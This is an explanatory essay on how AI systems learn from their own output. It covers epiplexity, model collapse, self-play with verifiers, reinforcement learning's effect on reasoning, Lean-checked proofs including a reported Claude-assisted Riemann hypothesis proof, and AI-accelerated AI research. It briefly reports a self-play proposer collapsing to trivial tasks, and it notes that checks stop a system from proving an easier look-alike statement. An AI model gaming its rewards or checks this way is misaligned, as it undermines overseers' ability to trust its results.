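AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training it also found the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

The rules of the game and the learning procedure fit in a short program. By the classical measures, the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program, even though its weights take up megabytes and nobody supplied the openings or tactics it uses. But what it learned is specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

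### What a limited learner can gain

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the puzzle to an assumption of unlimited computing power. Someone who could calculate every possible chess game instantly would know the best move in every position from the rules alone, and would learn nothing from watching AlphaZero's games. A learner with limited computing power can't do this, so it learns when a computation exposes structure it couldn't otherwise reach. Mathematicians likewise learn from proofs, even though their theorems follow from axioms they already have.

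Finzi's group call the amount of structure that a limited learner can extract from data its *epiplexity*. To define it, they consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit and add up two lengths in bits:

length of the program + average of log₂(1/P(X))

P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data X, so the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the program with the smallest total, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second measures the part of the data that still looks random to this learner.

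Nobody can search through all programs, so the group estimates epiplexity from a neural network's training. The simple estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle, so the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000 = 1 million bits. For random digits the loss never falls, so the area is zero. For a repeating pattern, the loss might fall from 5 to 0 within 1,000 tokens, giving only 2,500 bits. Noise and trivial data both score low, as they should. The estimate is rough, and a more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

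Cellular automata show how computation can create something to learn. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained a transformer to predict the last row from the first.

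| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Loss during training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

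With rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so the last row is the first row moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in predictable ways, and the transformer could keep learning about them. All three programs are very short and do the same amount of computation, so the rule determines whether the result is structure, noise or almost nothing.

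High epiplexity does not show that the learner has found a law. The law behind rule 54 fits in one line. The travelling patterns are regularities that help a learner too limited to apply that line 48 times. In another experiment, Finzi's group let some networks work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing power, these networks did worse than the ones that predicted the answer directly. Above a certain level of computing power, they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the one-line rule.

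Finzi and colleagues also stress that data with high epiplexity won't necessarily help with a given task. They trained transformers on chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, since working backwards from a board to the moves is harder. After fine-tuning, the board-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

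Su, Potapczynski and colleagues report in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven other tests. The correlation was 0.88, but it rests on only five collections of text. They also trained a text generator by rewarding it for raising the epiplexity of another model's training data, with no outside check on what it wrote. The generated text improved the other model's scores on language tests. This is encouraging, but a consistent set of false statements can have as much structure as a true one, so high epiplexity doesn't make data accurate.

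The data processing inequality still holds for facts about the outside world. A model can't learn more about a real coin by simulating its flips, whereas AlphaZero could learn from its own games because they revealed consequences of rules it already had.

### How a bell curve collapses

A model's mistakes also enter the data it makes. When models train repeatedly on model-made data, they can lose variety and accuracy, even in a very simple case. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

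Suppose a model can represent only a bell curve, so it learns just the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of a set of numbers. It fits a curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new numbers from that curve, fits another curve to those new numbers alone, and so on.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the numbers most probable. For a bell curve, this means using the sample's own mean and variance. But a sample's mean lies in the middle of that particular sample, so the numbers are slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the variance comes out too small. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the true value, where n is the number of samples. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round:

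expected variance after k rounds = 0.99^k × original variance

After 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original, and after 500 it is below 1%.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the curve still shrinks to a single point. With 100 samples, the corrected variance is typically about 14% too high or too low. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall multiplies the variance by 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 over two rounds, so a typical run still loses about 1% a round.

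The collapse is slow when there are many samples. With 100 samples, the curve has at least a 90% chance of shrinking to a tenth of its width within about 1,840 rounds, according to a formula derived by Suresh and colleagues. With a million samples, the same guarantee takes about 18 million rounds. Rare items disappear much sooner. If a model learns only how often each word occurs, a word that appears once in a large dataset has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive.

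This matters for finding laws because the rare cases, like the strong cyclones left out of FourCastNet's training data, may be the ones that distinguish a law from a rule of thumb.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found a similar decline in a language model with 125 million weights (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages from those articles until it had produced a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, later models predicted real text less well and repeated themselves. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition made the results worse. When they mixed 10% of the original articles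 into each round, performance fell only slightly.

The model was small, and the group generated text with beam search, a method that looks for highly probable continuations. This probably sped up the loss of unusual text. A bigger difference from normal practice is that AI developers can keep their human data.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write as many stories as there were in the original set, and trained a new model from scratch. When each new set replaced the last, the loss on the original kind of story rose. When the group kept all the earlier sets, including the original, the loss stayed the same or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories too, so "real" here just means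 the data that the models should match.)

The group also proved a version of this for a simple model that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs. If each new dataset replaces the old one, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate instead, the newest set makes up only 1/i of the total in round i and adds 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

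A bigger dataset doesn't have the same effect if all of it is synthetic. When Gerstgrasser's group replaced the old stories with ever larger sets of new ones, their models still got worse, though more slowly. In the simple model, the error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. Faster growth can help, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how quickly the sample size has to increase. For the bell curve, doubling it every round would limit the total expected loss of variance to about 1% + ½% + ¼% + … = 2%. But after 20 doublings, each round would need more than 100 million samples.

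A model can get worse even when the real data is kept. In Gerstgrasser's experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. Keeping the error bounded prevents collapse but isn't enough for self-improvement, which requires the error to fall.

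### Harm from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They find that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop helping. Their proof also concerns a model that makes predictions from a weighted sum of inputs. In the simplest case, its error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

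Here d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, σ² is the amount of noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers is from the true one. Increasing n shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.01, and the first falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If 1% is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the first needs a million examples to fall that low. So a 1% share imposes a limit, but the limit matters only when the error is already very small or the synthetic data are very wrong. In a test with a small language model, Dohmatob's group found that moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the gains from additional data. They expected these gains to level off, but didn't train long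 enough to see it.

The two groups use the word "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that the error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that the error stays above what real data alone would achieve. If a model's error levels off at 0.01 and real data alone would have given a lower error, the model has collapsed only in the second sense.

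They also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser's simple model makes errors only because its samples are finite, so its errors shrink as the original dataset grows. Dohmatob's group assume that the synthetic answers follow a fixed wrong rule, that their share of the data never shrinks, and that the developer neither filters them nor separates them from the real data during training.

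Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards removes the limit, while randomly mixing the two gives the same sort of error floor. When the synthetic data come first, they only set the starting point, and enough real data can correct any error in it. The synthetic stage is therefore useful if it gives the real stage a better starting point than untrained weights would.

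The kind of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing rephrased web text with natural text did no harm in a single round of training, while textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often did. This makes sense because a rephrased article still takes its content from the original.

Another remedy is to keep a model's output out of later training sets. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists hidden watermarks as one way to recognise that output. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies an idealised learner that must produce new valid sentences in an unknown language, when some of the examples it receives may be its own earlier outputs. These outputs don't prevent success if the learner could otherwise succeed after a fixed number of examples, whatever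 the language. Under weaker guarantees, they can make success impossible. The learner can't always safely ignore every sentence it has already produced, because some were correct and may also appear as genuine examples.

### What has to come from outside

Xie and Hu write that collapse becomes inevitable when generative models train only on synthetic data, but AlphaZero trained only on its own games and kept improving. The models in the collapse experiments learned to imitate their training data, including the mistakes. AlphaZero also learned from the result of each game, which the rules determined, so a bad move didn't look good just because AlphaZero played it often.

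A verifier can similarly improve the data a language model trains on. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 57 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones, so the next model trains on data that is about 97% correct. If the verifier accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, the data would still be 60% correct. This is a risk when a model judges its own work. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gained little from choosing among its own formulas.

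A verifier can only select from what the model produces, so it can't bring back a kind of solution that the model has stopped trying. Its verdicts also become less informative as the model improves. If a model passes with probability q, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it passes 99% of the time. To keep learning, the model needs harder problems, which may partly explain why gains in language-model self-play tend to level off.

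A proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic, just as the result of a chess game follows from the rules of chess. A limited learner can learn a great deal from either, but nothing new about the physical world. Yang and colleagues distinguish between data that a model generates purely from its own weights and data that it gets by acting in an environment, for instance by running code or using a simulator. A real-world experiment can also provide facts that were in neither the model nor its rules.

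How much outside help a system needs to keep improving from its own data depends on the subject. In chess and mathematics, the rules determine what counts as success, so a system can make progress with the rules and enough computing power. In weather forecasting or biology, it also needs new observations. A model that had found Newton's law of gravitation could simulate any number of orbits and learn faster ways to calculate them, but it would need observations of Mercury to discover that the law is slightly wrong.

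## Experiments in which language models train on their own output

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determine who wins. Most of what language models write can't be scored by such rules, so researchers have tried other methods, from having the model grade its own output to running a proof checker. How far a model improves depends heavily on the scoring method.

### The basic loop

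Most of these experiments repeat four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a set.
2. A verifier scores the answers.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better ones.
4. The updated model goes back to the first step.

The third step has two main forms. *Rejection fine-tuning* throws away the failed answers and trains the model to imitate the successful ones word for word. *Reinforcement learning* also uses the failures, by making them less likely. In a common version called GRPO, each answer gets a weight:

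(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation cover all the attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model gets two of its eight attempts right. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes each correct answer more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.58.

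If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although the problems it never solves are the ones it most needs to learn from.

### Judging better than producing

A model that scores its own answers can improve only if it judges answers better than it produces them. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. The size of this advantage is called the *generation-verification gap*. One way to measure it is to subtract the accuracy of all the model's answers from the accuracy of the answers it accepts.

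In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, judge 100 model-written answers to logic puzzles. Half of the answers were correct. The model accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones, so 55% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 50% of all the answers, a gap of 5 points.

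Gains should stop when the gap closes, because the accepted answers are then no better than the rest, and training on them could make the model more confident but not more accurate. The gap is likely to close eventually, since each round of training removes mistakes that the model can recognise and leaves the ones it can't.

But it doesn't have to shrink in every round, because training can also improve the judge. After one round, Gemma 3 4B accepted 31 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so 78% of the accepted answers were correct.

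### Logic puzzles without an answer key

Qi's group wanted to know how close this kind of training comes to training with the true answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knaves. Bob can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't call himself a knave. So Bob is a knave and his statement is false, which makes Ann a knight. The group could make the puzzles harder by adding people, since two people allow four combinations of knights and knaves, and eight allow 256.

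In the first and simplest design, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer was accepted if at least 60% of the judgements were favourable and rejected if at least 60% were unfavourable. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In the second design, the model also wrote feedback on its answers and revised them, and the training data paired rejected answers with their accepted revisions. The third design repeated the first for three rounds. The fourth trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

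| Training of Gemma 3 4B | All puzzles solved | Puzzles with 6–8 people solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| One round with feedback and revision | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Easier puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Easier puzzles, then harder ones with true answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |

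Gemma trained only on puzzles with up to five people, yet its score on puzzles with six to eight people doubled. Qi and colleagues write that the model struggles to reach these larger puzzles without true answers. Their claim is fair if "reach" means solving the puzzles reliably, but even training with true answers raised the score only to about 30%.

The three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. If later gains kept shrinking at a similar rate, the score would level off at about 44.5%. Under Good's argument, gains that shrink this way produce endless improvement without an explosion. The last gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

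Larger models needed the true answers less. With feedback and revision, the 12-billion-weight Gemma rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with one round of true answers. However, a second round of true answers took the 4-billion-weight model much further than the first, so a second round might also have widened the gap between the two methods for the larger model.

The 1-billion-weight Gemma rose from 7.8% to at most 8.4%. At the start, it solved 21% of the puzzles with two or three people, while random guessing would solve about 19% if both sizes were equally common. A model this weak has little basis for judging answers. Revision didn't help this model because it spoiled almost as many answers as it fixed. For the 4-billion-weight model, one revision fixed 27 answers in 100 and spoiled 12.

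The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi's group trained Gemma 3 4B on mathematics and science questions, many of which have no answer that a program could check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a standard mathematics test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs of answers slightly lowered two of the scores. The group suspects that the model can't reliably tell a correct argument from a plausible but flawed one.

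### Models that set their own problems

People still supplied the problems for Qi's models. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets and solves small programming tasks. If a program doubles a number and adds 1, for example, the solver may have to work out what it returns for 3, find an input for which it returns 7, or write the program from a few inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The proposer, the part of the model that sets tasks, gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails, but none if the solver always fails. Starting from a single trivial program, Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model on programming and mathematics tests by about 10 points.

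R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues (2025), trained two copies of a model without an outside checker. One copy wrote questions and was rewarded most when the other copy's answers to the same question differed. The second copy then trained on these questions, with its majority answer treated as correct. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points.

Majority voting can produce wrong labels when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose a model makes 11 attempts at a question and gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time and training reinforces the mistake. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. But R-Zero favors questions on which the solver is unsure, and its labels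 are likely to be least accurate on those questions.

*SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero's gains levelled off after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero and Dr. Zero, a 2026 system for training search agents, peaked early and then declined. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

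Liu's group looked for the cause by running small-scale self-play like Absolute Zero's and measuring the epiplexity of the tasks, meaning how much structure a limited learner could extract from them. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply from round to round, whereas it should have stayed high or risen if self-play kept producing something new to learn. The solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks collapsed into a few patterns.

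In a separate experiment, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure. But as the solver grew, the amount it could learn rose and then fell, which the group attributes to larger models memorising the tasks instead of finding their structure. The group recommends improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity as it learns, and having it look for outside information that suits its current level. Their experiments support the diagnosis better than these remedies, which they didn't test together. They note that few researchers have validated epiplexity as a measure.

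*Survive or Collapse* (2026) identifies a more specific cause, which is adding tasks to the training data without first filtering them by running their code. Its experiments varied the rewards and switched this filter on or off. Without the filter, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. Training also collapsed in a simple artificial language of 15 operations, so quirks of real code weren't the cause. Surprisingly, when the solver's reward still came from the model itself, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to true answers.

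Successors that bring in outside knowledge or checks have done better. PasoDoble, which bases its questions on pretraining text, kept improving beyond R-Zero's plateau. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, an 8-billion-weight model that invents and solves planning problems, such as how to meet demand at the lowest cost. Conventional optimisation software checks its work. Without any expert-labelled examples, OPT-Zero beat GLM-5, a general-purpose model with 744 billion weights, on such problems. The gain is large, but it comes from a narrow field where software can check answers very well.

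Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed a wider range of self-improvement methods. They also found that most levelled off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated depended on outside benchmarks and human-designed evaluation criteria.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Even when a model improves, it may only be getting more reliable at things it could already do. In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better on the first try after this training, but the original versions caught up when both had enough tries. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

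Training can greatly improve a model's first-try score while adding little to its score over many tries. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. Training that raised its success rate on each try from 1% to 50% could therefore raise its 256-try score by only about 8 percentage points.

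The knights-and-knaves results fit this account. Three rounds of training raised Gemma's first-try score from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries stayed at about 78%.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same when the reward was based on true answers. They tested Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The last column shows results for a mixture of the two models.

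| Tries per problem | Before training | After training | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

To make the mixture, Zhang's group let the untrained model write the solution but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing those tokens recovered around 90% of the first-try gain.

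The trained model consistently began with the word "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when a check was useful.

The mixture solved significantly more problems in 256 tries than the trained model did, though its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance. Training had made the model's answers less varied. Sixteen of its solutions to a problem had about three different openings, compared with almost 16 for the untrained model. The trained model's 256-try score therefore understates how useful its choices are. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training created new lines of reasoning.

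Luck also raises scores when a model gets many tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. This probably helps the untrained model more, since its answers vary more. An equal score at 256 tries is therefore weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems.

### A case where training added something

To show that training adds ability, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, arranged this by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial puzzle. Its rules replace a group of letters with one letter. If dff becomes b, ae becomes c, and bc becomes a, then a solver can reduce dffae to a single letter in three steps:

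dffae → bae → bc → a

The model first trained on chains of single steps in both directions, then had to reduce long words to a given letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, not directly on whether the steps in between followed the rules. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder puzzles one step at a time.

With 1,024 tries per puzzle, the model solved 10 of the 16 puzzles at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. It failed all 16 × 1,024 tries at each of the two hardest levels, so its average success rate at each was probably below 0.02%. After reinforcement learning, it solved puzzles at these levels within 16 tries.

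The model did this by developing shortcuts. It combined consecutive steps, turning "bae" directly into "a", and carried out independent steps together, turning "dffae" into "bc". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid. The combined steps started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The model also reused the shortcuts on new puzzles.

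Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It trains the model to imitate everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the shortcut, while GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in 75% of the failures and 50% of the successes.

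The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning built them from parts the model already had, and only if that data had included runs of several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

Abdulsalam's group then gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the circuits that were too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, within 16 tries, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. In 7 of the 9 circuits where the group tested for it, the model also correctly used one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

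These results show that reinforcement learning can produce methods that a model almost never used before. But much of the difficulty came from the token limit. The untrained model could already do each individual step, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of the hard puzzles by a longer method.

### From reliable steps to new solutions

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making a model more reliable at each step can enable it to solve a long problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so it would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 36% of the time. The same improvement can be described as greater reliability on single steps or as a new ability to solve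 whole problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving a model at the solvable parts of harder tasks. This also explains how Abdulsalam's model solved problems on which it would otherwise have earned no reward. It learned shortcuts on easier puzzles, where it sometimes succeeded, and then applied them to harder ones.

When a model can't learn a missing step from anything within its reach, the step has to come from outside. Cai's group gave five models 256 tries at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of their ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' 256-try score on mathematics tests by an average of 0.5 points. The group then tried three rounds of training in which each model first studied a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems that it never or almost never solved,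 and then went through reinforcement learning. This raised the 256-try score by an average of 9.8 points. A small amount of outside help can therefore teach a model to solve problems that it can't learn to solve from its own attempts, but the improvement no longer comes from the model alone.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

In mathematics, a model can use an exact verifier such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds, which removes the main weakness of models that judge their own answers.

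Checking individual steps helps even more than checking whole answers. In the 20-step example, a model that learned only whether its final answer was right would need about a million attempts. If a checker examined each step as the model wrote it, the model could retry that step until it passed, and at an average of two tries per step it would need only about 40 tries at single steps. Real proofs are harder because a valid step may not help complete the proof, but a researcher can often divide a long proof into smaller results that Lean can check separately.

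On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

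About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker is good at catching.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

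The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A day after its release, the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct, after several independent proof checkers had validated it.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had already done so. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in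 Mathlib. Claude therefore couldn't have succeeded by proving an easier statement that only looked like the hypothesis.

These solutions to open problems go beyond recall, but they may still rely on known ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things that "people had toyed with". His first impression was that the Riemann proof worked quite differently, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. A new combination of old ideas can still be a real discovery, just as the shortcuts of Abdulsalam's model were new although every step in them was familiar.

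Claude had human help with the Riemann proof. In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the right analogous case. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Anthropic, when Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis in August, it found a new result about the zeta function but not a proof. It is unclear how much of the later success was due to Alpöge's guidance and how much to a better model.

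The proofs also don't show that a system improved itself, because writing and checking proofs, the first two steps of the loop, don't change the model's weights. A company could train the next model on the proofs, but how much that model improved would depend on whether it learned methods that work on other problems. People also chose the problems, built the proof checker and trained the models.

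The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* instead suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

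A computer can test many things in AI research, such as whether a program runs faster. But no proof checker can establish in advance that a new training method will produce a more capable model. Someone has to train the model and measure the result, which can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and the measurement may miss what matters.

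## AI systems doing the research that improves AI

AI companies improve their models by writing code, running experiments and measuring the results, and the models now do much of this work. Anthropic credits better methods with most of its recent progress. Faster research could therefore produce better models sooner, and those models could speed up the research again. Today's models are very good at some parts of AI research and poor at others, unlike the machine Good imagined, so the rate of improvement depends on how much the parts they do poorly slow the research.

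### What Anthropic reports about its own work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

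Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they did not save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

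Thomas Kwa (2026) of the evaluation group METR tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest version of the model,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

so eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or 2.83.

The estimated rise in output hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Output rises 2.75-fold if code is a poor substitute and 3.07-fold if it is a good one. In the first case, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding became 23 times faster and that researchers cut it to 17% of their time. In the second, coding became only 4.2 times faster but now takes up 95% of their time. In the extreme case where code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, researchers would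 never want more than twice as much code as before. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code is of little use.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in output to about 2.1-fold. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5-fold, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

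Research also needs computing power, which AI coding doesn't supply. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labour becomes 2.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. On these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the speed of research.

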